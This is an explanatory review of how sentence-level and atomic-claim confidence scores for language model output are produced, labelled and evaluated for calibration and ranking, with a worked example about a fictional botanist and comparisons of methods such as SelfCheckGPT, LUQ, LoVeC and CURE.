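# Sentence-level confidence scores as estimated probabilities of truth in language model output

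## Sentences, truth labels and the meaning of calibration

A sentence-level confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that a sentence written by a language model is true. Language models write false statements as fluently as true ones, and longer answers tend to contain both. A reader who knows that an answer is mostly right still has to find the part that is wrong. Reliable scores could help by showing which sentences are most likely to be false. Researchers study both how to produce these scores and whether they can be treated as probabilities of truth.

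### One biography at three scales

Suppose someone asks a model for a short biography of Maren Solvik, a fictional botanist. In this example, Solvik was Norwegian, was born in Bergen in 1874, studied coastal mosses, published a handbook on them in 1909 and never worked abroad. The model returns five sentences and gives each one a confidence score.

| $i$ | Sentence $s_i$ | Score $c_i$ | Atomic claims |
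|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maren Solvik was a Norwegian botanist. | 0.9 | She was Norwegian (true). She was a botanist (true). |
| 2 | She was born in Bergen in 1871. | 0.6 | She was born in Bergen (true). She was born in 1871 (false). |
| 3 | She studied coastal mosses. | 0.8 | She studied coastal mosses (true). |
| 4 | In 1909 she published a handbook on them. | 0.4 | She published a handbook on coastal mosses (true). It came out in 1909 (true). |
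| 5 | She also taught in Paris. | 0.3 | She taught in Paris (false). |

In symbols, the response is a list of pairs,

$$\{(s_1,c_1),(s_2,c_2),\dots,(s_n,c_n)\},\qquad c_i\in[0,1],$$

which is also how Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, write the output of LoVeC, their method for training a model to add scores as it goes.

The last column of the table splits the sentences into atomic claims, which are short, self-contained statements that each carry one piece of information. The biography has eight of these, and each would get its own score. The whole passage could also be treated as one unit with a single score, either the mean of the sentence scores, here 0.6, or the result of a separate calculation.

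The biography's accuracy depends on the unit being scored. Six of the eight claims are true (75%), and three of the five sentences are entirely true (60%). On a strict reading, the passage as a whole is false because it contains errors. Sentence 2 is hard to label as true or false because it is half right, and such sentences are common in real model output. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies of real people, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

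### Where truth labels come from

To test a score, a researcher needs a truth label $y_i$ for the scored unit. For an invented biography, the researcher already knows the labels. For real text, a fact-checker has to supply them, whether that is a person, a model or a chain of programs. The usual procedure, which dates back to FActScore, extracts the atomic claims from a text, retrieves evidence for each, and compares each claim with its evidence.

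Min and colleagues first did this with people. They drew 183 names from Wikidata, all with Wikipedia pages, and asked three commercial systems for a biography of each. Annotators split every biography into atomic facts, starting from a draft split by an older OpenAI model. A second group then marked each fact as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the prompt. The FActScore of a response $R$ with a set of facts $A$ is the share that the knowledge source $C$ supports:

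$$f(R)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\mathbb{1}[a\text{ is supported by }C].$$

ChatGPT scored 58% in 2023. The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts weigh the same, and that the source does not contradict itself. Truth is also deliberately defined relative to a source, so a correct fact that Wikipedia omits counts against the model.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues automated it. One model splits the text into facts, a search component fetches passages from Wikipedia, and another model reads each fact beside its passages and answers "True" or "False". The best variants came within two percentage points of the human FActScore, but this agreement in totals overstates how accurately the checker judges single facts. ChatGPT judged single facts better than a smaller model did, but most of its mistakes were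 unsupported facts marked as true, so its totals came out too high. The smaller model's mistakes went in both directions and cancelled out. That is acceptable for ranking whole models, but a test of confidence scores uses every verdict separately, so mistakes can't cancel out.

Later systems have kept the same basic method but changed its parts. SAFE, from 2024, replaced Wikipedia with web search. It also added a step, now common, that *TriQua* (2026) describes as decontextualization. For example, "she was born in Bergen" becomes "Maren Solvik was born in Bergen", which a search engine can look up. VeriScore, from the same year as SAFE, extracts only claims that evidence could settle, which excludes opinions. It is still in regular use. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) used it to check each claim against ten web search results, and *Only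 Say What You Know* (2026) ran it with GPT-5 as the checking model. The newest systems use one model trained to manage the whole process. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a system of this kind that groups related claims, searches only where its confidence is low and reuses the results. It needs about three searches per response, compared with between 16 and 107 for earlier pipelines.

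Cheaper labels can be wrong. On a benchmark with human annotations, Zheng and colleagues found that EAVer labelled 36% of unsupported claims as supported, VeriScore 50% and SAFE 66%. Amatya and colleagues also found that changing the evidence source or the judging model affected factuality results more than any of the five training methods they compared.

An atomic claim normally gets a binary label, 1 for true and 0 for false. A sentence can also get a binary label, with any false part making the whole sentence false, so sentence 2 gets 0. Alternatively, it can get a graded label, anywhere from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues use graded labels. They give GPT-4o the sentence and the evidence and ask it to rate the sentence from 0 (completely incorrect) to 10 (completely correct), with 4 to 6 for a mix of accurate and inaccurate details. They divide the rating by ten to get the label, which would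 be near 0.5 for sentence 2.

Min and colleagues argued against such partial credit because annotators may disagree about what "partly supported" means. Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence to the contrary. Two annotators rated 312 sentences with the same instructions, and their ratings correlated at 0.91 with each other and, on average, at 0.88 with GPT-4o's. The check was small and used a rank correlation, which measures only whether the ratings fall in a similar order. A checker that rated nearly everything two points too high could do just as well on it, but its ratings would still spoil a test of calibration, which depends on their actual values.

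Another option is to choose tasks that need no checker. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) give models problems such as multiplying two matrices, where a program can compute the full correct answer in advance and compare each entry of the model's answer with it. The labels are then free of noise, but the findings may not carry over to prose such as biographies.

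### Confidence in an output, uncertainty about a prompt

Papers on the subject use "confidence" and "uncertainty" for two different quantities. In the definitions Zhang and colleagues adopt, uncertainty depends only on the prompt and describes how much the model's possible answers vary, while confidence also depends on the particular output.

Suppose the model is asked ten times when Solvik was born, and it answers 1874 five times, 1871 four times and 1880 once. The spread of those answers is the model's uncertainty about the question, which has a single value, whereas confidence has a value for each answer. If we measure confidence simply by how often an answer recurs, it is 0.5 for 1874, 0.4 for 1871 and 0.1 for 1880. The same model may call Solvik a botanist all ten times, so a biography with uncertain dates can still contain sentences that merit high confidence. The $c_i$ in the table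 are confidences in this sense.

### Calibration and ranking

Scores are calibrated when they agree with frequencies. Of all the sentences that receive 0.8, about 80% should be true, and the same should hold at every other value. For binary labels the condition reads

$$\Pr(y=1\mid c=q)=q\qquad\text{for every }q\in[0,1].$$

Calibration is a property of a collection of scores, not of any single score. Sentence 4 is true and got 0.4, which is consistent with calibration because two in five of the sentences a calibrated forecaster scores at 0.4 are true.

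Ranking is the ability to score true units above false ones, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Amit and colleagues point out that a score used only for ranking can be any real number, whereas calibration makes sense only for numbers from 0 to 1 that are interpreted as probabilities.

Scores can be well calibrated but rank sentences poorly, or the reverse. Three of Solvik's five sentences are true, so a model that gave all five a score of 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated on this text but would not help a reader find the two errors. If the true sentences instead got 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 and the false ones 0.96 and 0.95, the ranking would be perfect, but the scores would imply about one error in thirty sentences when the actual rate is two in five. A good ranking is enough for an editor who has time to check two sentences, but a program that publishes every sentence scored above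 0.9 without human review needs calibrated scores.

### The metrics, worked by hand

Take the strict binary labels for the biography, $y=(1,0,1,1,0)$, and the original scores, $c=(0.9,0.6,0.8,0.4,0.3)$.

The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, is the mean squared difference between score and label:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2=\frac{0.01+0.36+0.04+0.36+0.09}{5}=0.172.$$

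A lower Brier score is better. Sentences 2 and 4 contribute most of the total because one is false but has a confidence of 0.6, and the other is true but has a confidence of 0.4. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster does best on average by reporting its actual probability estimate.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares scores with frequencies directly. It sorts the units into $K$ bins of similar scores, takes the gap in each bin between the mean score $\bar c_k$ and the share of true units $\bar y_k$, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of units $n_k$ in the bin:

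$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\lvert\bar y_k-\bar c_k\rvert.$$

With two bins, split at 0.5, the upper one holds sentences 1, 2 and 3. Their mean score is 0.767 and two of the three are true, a gap of 0.10. The lower bin holds sentences 4 and 5, with a mean score of 0.35 and one true sentence of two, a gap of 0.15. So

$$\text{ECE}=\tfrac35(0.10)+\tfrac25(0.15)=0.12.$$

The error depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin, the mean score and the share of true sentences are both 0.6, so the error is zero.

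AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true unit outscores a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(c_i>c_j\mid y_i=1,\;y_j=0).$$

Three true and two false sentences make six true-false pairs. The true sentence has the higher score in five of them. In the sixth, sentence 4 is true but scores 0.4, while sentence 2 is false and scores 0.6. AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

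The two artificial sets of scores from the discussion of ranking come out as follows beside the original.

| Scores on sentences 1 to 5 | Brier | ECE (two bins) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.172 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 on every sentence | 0.240 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.99, 0.96, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 | 0.365 | 0.37 | 1 |

The Brier score depends on both calibration and ranking, which is why the original scores do best on it even though they are not the best on either of the other two measures.

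For tests that cover many responses, Amit and colleagues distinguish a pooled AUROC, which compares units across all responses, from one that compares only units within the same response. Suppose a second biography, of somebody famous, is added to Solvik's, with five true sentences that all score 0.95. The pooled AUROC rises from 0.83 to 0.94 because the new sentences add ten easy pairs, but the AUROC within the Solvik text is still 0.83. A high pooled value may therefore mean only that the model can tell easy subjects from hard ones.

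If labels can be graded and sentence 2 gets 0.5, then $y=(1,0.5,1,1,0)$. The Brier formula stays the same, and the score drops to 0.102. For ECE, $\bar y_k$ becomes the average label in the bin, as *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) spells out. ECE is then 0.10, close to the earlier 0.12, but the scores in the upper bin go from too high under strict labels (0.767 against 0.667) to too low under graded labels (0.767 against 0.833). Whether the model counts as overconfident about the sentences in that bin therefore depends on how the checker labels a sentence with one wrong birth year.

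The name ECE-M, for the graded version, comes from Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, who meant something more demanding by it. They noticed that "70% confident" is ambiguous for a long answer. It can mean a 70% chance that the answer is entirely correct, or certainty that the answer is 70% correct. Their remedy is to ask for a whole distribution, with a probability $h_\ell$ for each level of correctness $\ell$ (for example 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1). ECE-M computes a calibration error at each level and weights it by how often that level occurs:

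$$\text{ECE-M}=\sum_{\ell}\Pr(y=\ell)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,\lvert\Pr(y=\ell\mid h_\ell)-h_\ell\rvert\,\big].$$

This formula requires more than one number per sentence. Zhang and colleagues have only one, and they report ECE-M without giving its formula, so they presumably use the binned average.

AUROC needs true and false units, so with graded labels Spearman correlation takes over the measurement of ranking. It replaces scores and labels by their ranks, with tied values sharing an average rank, and computes the ordinary correlation between the two lists:

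$$\rho=\operatorname{corr}\big(\operatorname{rank}(c),\operatorname{rank}(y)\big).$$

A value of 1 means the two lists have the same order, 0 means their orders are unrelated, and $-1$ means one order is the reverse of the other. For the biography, the scores have ranks 5, 3, 4, 2, 1 and the graded labels have ranks 4, 2, 4, 4, 1, which gives $\rho=0.67$.

Calibration and ranking quality also diverge in real data. Zhang and colleagues tested several existing methods with the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on WildHallu, a set of questions about things that chatbot users had asked about. When they prompted the model for scores, ECE-M was low at 0.06, but Spearman correlation was only 0.09, roughly what a nearly constant score would produce. LUQ, a method that samples several answers and measures how far they agree, was worse calibrated but ranked sentences better, with an ECE-M of 0.215 and a correlation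 of 0.57. Plain prompting had the better Brier score, 0.108 compared with 0.145 for LUQ, even though its scores barely distinguished accurate sentences from inaccurate ones.

### Three positions

Researchers disagree about which unit of text should get a confidence score. Zhang and colleagues score each sentence, as a compromise between detail and effort that leaves the text as people read it. Advocates of scoring atomic claims point to cases like Solvik's birth, where one score has to cover a correct place and a wrong year. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* adds that models which look well calibrated over whole responses do worse on individual claims. Others score the whole passage, as Huang and colleagues do with their distribution, or express confidence in the prose itself. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) takes this last approach and tests the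 forecasts that a reader makes from the text. The choice of unit also raises the question of what event a score refers to. The 0.6 on sentence 2 could be the probability that all of it is true or that most of it is true, and these probabilities differ. Researchers also disagree about which unit a model can score more reliably, and about whether the score should come from the model's own written estimate, agreement among repeated samples or the probabilities it gives to words. Some would train a model until its scores are calibrated, while others would correct the raw scores afterwards with labelled data. Nearly all the evidence relies on labels from fallible checkers, so how much the existing tests have settled is open to dispute.

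## The case for scoring each sentence

The simplest argument for scoring sentences is that they are already in the text, while atomic claims have to be written, usually by another language model. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared scoring methods on answers from five models. They split the answers into sentences with spaCy, an ordinary text-processing library, but needed an extra model call per answer to extract the claims. If the extracting model drops or distorts a detail, the score no longer applies to what the original model wrote.

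An answer also has far fewer sentences than claims to score. GPT-4o's biographies in that study averaged 96 words, or about 5 sentences and 24 claims. Bouchard and colleagues scored each unit by comparing it with ten other answers to the same prompt, so sentences took about 50 comparisons per prompt and claims about 250. On one graphics processor, scoring a dataset took half an hour by sentence and two and a half hours by claim. These times exclude generating the ten extra answers, which both approaches need, so the overall speedup is less than fivefold.

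A score at the end of a sentence also clearly applies to that sentence. Claim scores need a separate list or a way of mapping each claim back to the words it came from, and a reader of a 96-word biography would face 24 scores. Zhang and colleagues cite ease of interpretation as one reason for scoring sentences in LoVeC. This is plausible, but they did not test it on readers.

Numeric scores also let a program highlight every sentence that scores below 0.5, or send those sentences to a human checker, without changing the text. Hedges such as "I believe" become part of the text, and software can't easily sort or filter by them. Filtering by claim takes more work than filtering by sentence, because a language model has to write a new answer from the remaining claims, while a program can simply delete low-scoring sentences. A cutoff of 0.5 would remove the last two sentences of the Solvik biography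 and leave three that still read properly. But deleting a sentence can make the next one unclear. If the program removed "She studied coastal mosses" and kept the next sentence, readers wouldn't know what Solvik's handbook was about.

Splitting text into sentences is fairly easy, but a full stop may belong to an initial or an abbreviation, and headings, table rows and list items are often not sentences. A bad split can produce a fragment such as "Petersburg in 1909", which is neither true nor false. The problem mostly affects existing text, because a model that writes its own scores marks the sentence boundaries as it goes.

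### Agreement between samples

The first influential method for scoring sentences used repeated sampling. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, reasoned that a fact the model has learned will recur when it is asked again, whereas invented details will vary. To test this, they had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators labelled 27% of the 1,908 sentences accurate, 33% partly wrong ("minor inaccurate") and 40% entirely made up ("major inaccurate"). Two annotators labelled 201 of the sentences, and their agreement by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.60 for the three labels and 0.75 when the two kinds of error counted as one.

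For each passage, Manakul and colleagues sampled 20 more from the same prompt and compared every original sentence with every sample. In the most accurate of their five comparison methods, they asked ChatGPT whether the sample supported the sentence and scored "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. The average over the 20 samples is the sentence's inconsistency score, and a high score means the sentence is probably false. Another method used a much smaller natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

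They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the sentences scored as most suspicious are wrong. A random ordering would get 0.73, the share of sentences with any error. ChatGPT's comparisons reached 0.93 and the NLI classifier 0.92, while the best measure based on GPT-3's own word probabilities reached 0.88. Averaging the sentence scores also gave a passage score that correlated at 0.78 with the human labels.

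Some of that success came from easy cases. In 32 of the passages, GPT-3 had made up everything. When Manakul and colleagues set those aside and looked only for entirely false sentences in the rest, the best result was 0.53, compared with 0.30 for a random ordering. This test is closer to a reader's task of finding the false sentence in a mostly sensible answer. The best version also needed 20 queries per sentence, or about 38,000 for the dataset. Fewer samples might be enough, since using four instead of 20 lowered the passage-level correlation only from 0.78 to 0.76.

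LUQ, a sampling method introduced in the previous section, applies the same idea to longer answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) noticed that long answers to the same question look alike even when their facts differ. They asked the model Yi-34B-Chat three times for a biography of Jonathan Haagensen. One answer called him Danish, two called him Brazilian, and all three gave different birth dates. Measures that compared whole passages still gave low uncertainty scores. Comparing one sentence at a time makes such conflicts easier to detect.

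For each sentence and each sampled answer, LUQ takes the classifier's probabilities of entailment, $p^{\text{ent}}$, and contradiction, $p^{\text{con}}$, and ignores the third option, "neutral". Averaged over $m$ samples, the score for a sentence $s$ is

$$c(s)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{p^{\text{ent}}_j}{p^{\text{ent}}_j+p^{\text{con}}_j}.$$

Take "She was born in Bergen in 1871" from the Solvik biography, and suppose the model writes three more biographies.

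| Sampled biography | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Bergen in 1871 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Born in Bergen in 1874 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Born in Bergen, no year given | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The sentence gets the average of the three ratios, 0.60. LUQ then averages the sentence scores in an answer to get the model's confidence in that answer. It does this for every sampled answer, and the model's uncertainty about the prompt is one minus the overall average.

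The ratio was not new. Because it leaves out the neutral class, it equals one minus the score from SelfCheckGPT's NLI version. LUQ added the averaging over all the answers, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested only the resulting passage-level score. Its correlation with the factual accuracy of the answers ranged from −0.60 for GPT-4 to −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. A negative correlation is the desired result because uncertainty should fall as accuracy rises. These correlations don't measure how well LUQ identifies the false sentences within an answer.

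Ignoring the neutral class can give a sentence a high score from a sample that doesn't support it. The biography in the third row of the table gives no birth year, so it can't confirm the sentence, yet it contributes 0.75. The problem is worse when a sample doesn't mention the subject at all. If no other biography mentions Paris, the classifier might give "She also taught in Paris" 0.96 for neutral, 0.01 for entailment and 0.03 for contradiction, which makes the ratio 0.25. Swapping the entailment and contradiction probabilities would raise it to 0.75. Bouchard and colleagues also tried the plain entailment probability, which stays low in both cases. Its calibration error for sentences was no worse than LUQ's in any of their ten combinations of model and dataset. On biographies it ranged from 0.13 to 0.17, compared with 0.15 to 0.43 for LUQ's ratio.

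Zhang, Liu and colleagues also meant LUQ's scores to rank answers, not to be probabilities of truth, and they explicitly set calibration aside. A score of 0.60 measures agreement among samples, which can agree on something false. When Yi-34B-Chat wrote three biographies of the actor Chadwick Boseman, one gave his birth date as 29 November 1976 and two gave the same day in 1977. All three also gave his death as August 2020, at age 43, which is possible only if he was born in 1976. A sentence with the correct year would therefore get less support than one with 1977.

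### Scores written with the text

LoVeC, also from a team led by Caiqi Zhang, replaces this sampling with a score that the model writes itself. Zhang's team published it in July 2026 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, and intends its scores, unlike LUQ's, as probabilities of truth. The model writes a whole number from 0 to 10 after each sentence, and dividing by ten gives $c_i$. The instructions describe 0 as "likely incorrect" and 10 as "very likely correct". Because only eleven values are possible, the scores can't distinguish a 96% chance from a 99% chance, which could matter to someone who wants to publish only nearly certain sentences.

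One example is an answer about stiff person syndrome, a rare autoimmune disorder. The model gave four of the answer's six sentences scores from 7 to 9. It gave a 4 to a sentence attributing the disease to a lack of dopamine and a 2 to one recommending antibiotics for an underlying bacterial infection. Both of these sentences are false, and a cutoff of 5, equivalent to a probability of 0.5, would catch them.

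Another example, about the US Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* ruling on expert evidence, is less reassuring. The model gave 5 to the false statement that every state had to adopt the new standard, but 8 to a sentence that wrongly assigns the job of evaluating the evidence to a court-appointed panel of scientists. The answer's last sentence, which got 10, correctly assigns it to the trial judge. A cutoff of 0.6 would remove the error about the states but keep the one about the panel.

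Zhang and colleagues tested LoVeC in two settings. In free-form tagging, the model writes scores as it answers a question. This is how people would normally use it, but models are hard to compare this way because each one writes different sentences. A model could look well calibrated just by sticking to safe, obvious statements, though there was little sign of that here. One trained version, called GRPO after its reinforcement-learning method, averaged 131 words per answer, compared with 134 before training, and its average factual accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.72.

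In iterative tagging, the text is fixed. The original, untrained model writes an answer, and the model under test then scores it one sentence at a time. If $q$ is the question and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to each possible score, it chooses

$$c_i=\underset{c\in\{0,\dots,10\}}{\arg\max}\;\pi\big(c\mid q,(s_1,c_1),\dots,(s_{i-1},c_{i-1}),s_i\big).$$

In iterative tagging, every method scores the same sentences and is judged against the same labels, so any difference in the results comes from the scores. This setting also suits text that must not be changed. However, it doesn't test the model on sentences it has just written, as free-form tagging does. On WildHallu, the Spearman correlation between the GRPO version's scores and the truth labels was 0.57 in iterative tagging and 0.63 in free-form tagging.

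Some evidence suggests that the end of a sentence is a sensible place for the score. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) altered and blocked signals inside language models to find out when they form the confidence they later state. The models gathered the relevant information from the words of the answer, stored it at the first position after the answer and retrieved it when they wrote the number. If the same is true of sentences within a longer text, a score placed right after a sentence comes when that information is available.

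LoVeC is also fast. On 792 WildHallu prompts, with Gemma-2-9B-It on a single A100 graphics processor, free-form tagging took about a twentieth of the time that LUQ did. LUQ generates several full answers and compares them, whereas LoVeC generates one answer with a few extra characters per sentence. The comparison excludes training, and the whole project took about 1,500 hours of processor time. Most of the speed comes from writing scores down instead of sampling, rather than from scoring whole sentences. A model could also write scores for atomic claims, although it would first have to write out the claims.

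### Context and earlier scores

In iterative tagging, the model's input includes the scores it gave to earlier sentences, which could bias its later scores. To test this, Zhang and colleagues hid the earlier scores, and the results got worse. For the GRPO version, Spearman correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.43, and the Brier score rose from 0.057 to 0.081. For the DPO version, which was trained on pairs of better and worse scorings, correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.52. Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier scores act as an anchor, which helps the model focus on the current sentence instead of rescoring the whole passage.

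There are other possible explanations. The models had learned to score text that already contained scores, so the result may simply reflect unfamiliar input. The models may also have been missing some of the text. According to the paper's formal description, the model in the hidden condition received only the question, the previous sentence and the current one, so from the third sentence on it would have lacked the earlier sentences.

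Zhang and colleagues conclude from this test that earlier scores don't affect a sentence's score, but such a large drop suggests that they do and that, on average, they help. A sentence's score may therefore depend on where the sentence appears and on how the model scored the sentences before it. A more direct test would replace an early score with a wrong one and see whether the later scores change.

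Sentences also need context when they contain pronouns. Nobody can judge "She also taught in Paris" without knowing who "she" is. But the scorer rarely works from the sentence alone. LoVeC has the question and the preceding text. SelfCheckGPT and LUQ compare the sentence with whole passages about the same person, which usually makes the reference clear, although the classifier could still make a mistake if a passage mentions two women.

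Claim extraction faces the same difficulty, which is why it needs decontextualization. Claimify, the extraction system in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), puts any context it has inferred in square brackets to show readers that it is less reliable than the rest of the claim. It might turn "John has called for peace" into "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". Sentence scoring avoids this guesswork as long as the sentence stays in its paragraph. If somebody copies the sentence elsewhere, the score may no longer make sense.

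Some sentences contain nothing to check. All three Boseman biographies end with praise for his legacy, which no evidence could prove or disprove. LoVeC's instructions still require a confidence score after every sentence. Bouchard and colleagues removed subjective claims from their tests but kept every sentence, because a sentence can mix facts with opinions. Their fact-checker also had to answer "no" whenever the evidence didn't support a statement, so a harmless compliment could count as an error.

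Sentences with no verifiable claims are easy to handle. Claimify labels a sentence "No verifiable claims" if its last stage finds nothing to extract, which happened 0.8% of the time, and a model that scores sentences could write a similar label instead of a number. Sentences that mix fact and opinion are harder. If the Solvik biography had said "In 1909 she published a delightful handbook on them", a score could apply to the date and the handbook but not to "delightful", and the reader could not tell this from the number alone.

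## The case for scoring each atomic claim

Splitting a sentence into atomic claims makes clear what each score applies to. "She was born in Bergen in 1871" becomes one claim about the place and one about the year, which might get 0.9 and 0.4 instead of a single score of 0.6. Each claim is also close to being plainly true or false, so a fact-checker doesn't have to decide how much credit a half-right sentence deserves. And a program can remove the year while keeping the birthplace.

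Filtering by sentence score can discard many true claims. Bouchard and colleagues found that in biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of claims but only 46% of sentences were correct. If claims were spread evenly across sentences, then even with a perfect scorer, deleting every sentence that contained an error would remove 54% of the claims to eliminate the 28% that were false. Nearly half of the deleted claims would be true. This estimate is rough because the sentence figure includes sentences with opinions, while the claim figure excludes subjective claims.

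### Word probabilities and graphs

One early way to score claims used the probabilities that a model gives to words as it writes. A low word probability can have causes that have nothing to do with truth. After "She was born in", a model may hesitate between giving a place and giving a year, or between two names for the same place. Only hesitation between rival places suggests that the model doesn't know the answer. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, tried to isolate this last kind with a measure they call claim-conditioned probability. It takes up to ten likely alternatives for each word and uses an NLI classifier to compare the text containing each alternative with the original. The score for a word $x$ is

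$$\text{CCP}(x)=\frac{\text{probability of alternatives with the same meaning}}{\text{probability of alternatives with the same or a contradictory meaning}},$$

where the original word counts among those with the same meaning.

Suppose the model gives "Bergen" a probability of 0.45, "1874" 0.35 and "Oslo" 0.05. The year isn't an alternative to Bergen, so the classifier should label it neutral, which excludes it from the calculation. The score for "Bergen" is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 0.9. The confidence in a claim is the product of its words' scores, with minor words such as "the" counting as 1.

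On English biographies from four models, this measure had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.71, which was 0.04 to 0.07 better than the next-best method for each model. On 100 claims labelled by hand, it reached 0.78, while FActScore's automatic checker reached 0.72 even though it had access to Wikipedia. The hand-labelled sample is small, and the method works only for models whose word probabilities are available.

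Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, instead sampled several answers to the same prompt, split them into claims, merged the duplicates and drew a graph linking each answer to every claim it supports. The number of links a claim has is the number of answers that support it, which is what ordinary sampling methods count. Jiang and colleagues got better results from closeness, the reciprocal of the average number of steps from a claim to everything else in the graph. If two claims each appear in two of five answers, the claim whose answers contain more of the other claims is closer to the rest of the graph and scores higher. For biographies written by GPT-4, using closeness instead of the count raised AUROC from 0.81 to 0.84.

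The advantage has since shrunk. Bouchard and colleagues tested newer models and found that measuring how strongly the samples support a claim came within 0.01 of the best AUROC in all ten combinations of model and dataset. With ten samples, this method takes 11 model calls beyond the original answer, compared with about 31 for the graph.

### Calibration claim by claim

Both earlier studies tested ranking but not calibration. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* applies the usual calibration condition to claims, so among claims with the same score, the share that is true should equal that score. The study tested seven models on biographies, on WildHallu and on LongFact, a set of 1,140 questions about 38 topics. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google Search results. The study compared five scoring methods. Two use 20 sampled answers,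 two use P(True), the probability that the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether a claim is true, and one prompts the model for a rating. The table shows the results for Llama3-8B-Instruct as ECE/AUROC.

| Method | Score | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling support | Share of samples that support the claim | 0.100 / 0.831 | 0.085 / 0.773 | 0.111 / 0.820 |
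| Support against conflict | Supporting samples as a share of supporting and conflicting ones | 0.374 / 0.642 | 0.126 / 0.585 | 0.219 / 0.654 |
| P(True), claim alone | Probability of "True" given only the claim | 0.326 / 0.745 | 0.143 / 0.698 | 0.192 / 0.793 |
| P(True) with context | Probability of "True" given the claim and its topic | 0.355 / 0.745 | 0.119 / 0.744 | 0.125 / 0.835 |
| Self-rating | Rating from 0 to 10 that the model writes | 0.268 / 0.711 | 0.035 / 0.669 | 0.053 / 0.798 |

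Sampling support did best on biographies, but self-rating had the lowest calibration error on the other two datasets. One likely reason is that Llama's biographies were less accurate, averaging 0.475 compared with 0.655 for its WildHallu answers. A model that rates most of its claims highly would therefore be more overconfident about biographies. With the larger, 70-billion-parameter version of Llama3, the self-rating error on biographies fell from 0.268 to 0.106, while the error of sampling support stayed at 0.100.

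The second method did badly because, much like LUQ's ratio, it ignores samples that don't mention a claim. If one sample supports a claim and the other 19 don't mention it, sampling support gives the claim a score of 0.05, but support against conflict gives it 1.

The study also averaged the claim scores in each response and compared the average with the share of the response's claims that were true. Errors were generally smaller for whole responses than for individual claims. In Mistral-7B's biographies, P(True) with context had an ECE of 0.248 for claims and 0.083 for responses. Averaging lets overconfidence in some claims cancel underconfidence in others, so the smaller error doesn't help a reader decide whether to trust a particular date.

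Scoring each claim may be better even when only one score for the whole passage is needed. When Llama3-8B rated its biographies as wholes, the ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.41 with factual accuracy. When it rated each claim and the researchers averaged the ratings, the correlation rose to 0.74. A weighted average of sampling support and self-rating, with weights that depend on how much the two disagree, also improved the scores for claims in Llama's biographies, lowering ECE to 0.041 and raising AUROC to 0.852.

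### Listing claims before writing the answer

These methods take a finished answer apart. CURE, the system in Liu and Wang (2026), *Think Through Uncertainty*, reverses the order. The model first reasons about the question, noting possible claims and its doubts about them. It then writes out a list

$$\{(a_1,p_1),(a_2,p_2),\dots,(a_N,p_N)\},$$

in which each $a_i$ is a claim that somebody could check by itself and each $p_i$ is its estimated probability of being true. A program removes the claims below a chosen threshold, and the model composes an answer from the rest, with each remaining claim's score beside it.

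For the Solvik biography, the list might include "Maren Solvik was born in Bergen" at 0.9 and "Maren Solvik was born in 1871" at 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the answer would say only that she was born in Bergen. The model would have written the claim first, so no one would need to work out which words of a finished text the 0.9 applied to.

This format doesn't produce good probabilities by itself, so Liu and Wang trained the model to improve its scores and its accuracy. The share of correct claims in its biographies rose from 45.7% to 65.9%. The scores still separated true claims from false ones only moderately well, with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.68 on all three main benchmarks.

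### Removing doubtful claims

Filtering claims and then rewriting the answer also works with models that have had no special training. Jiang and colleagues call this uncertainty-aware decoding. Their method collects claims from several sampled answers, removes those with low scores and uses a language model to turn the rest into coherent text. Because it draws on several answers, it can include a true claim that the original answer left out. With closeness as the score, it produced 70% more true claims at 95% accuracy than the best competing method.

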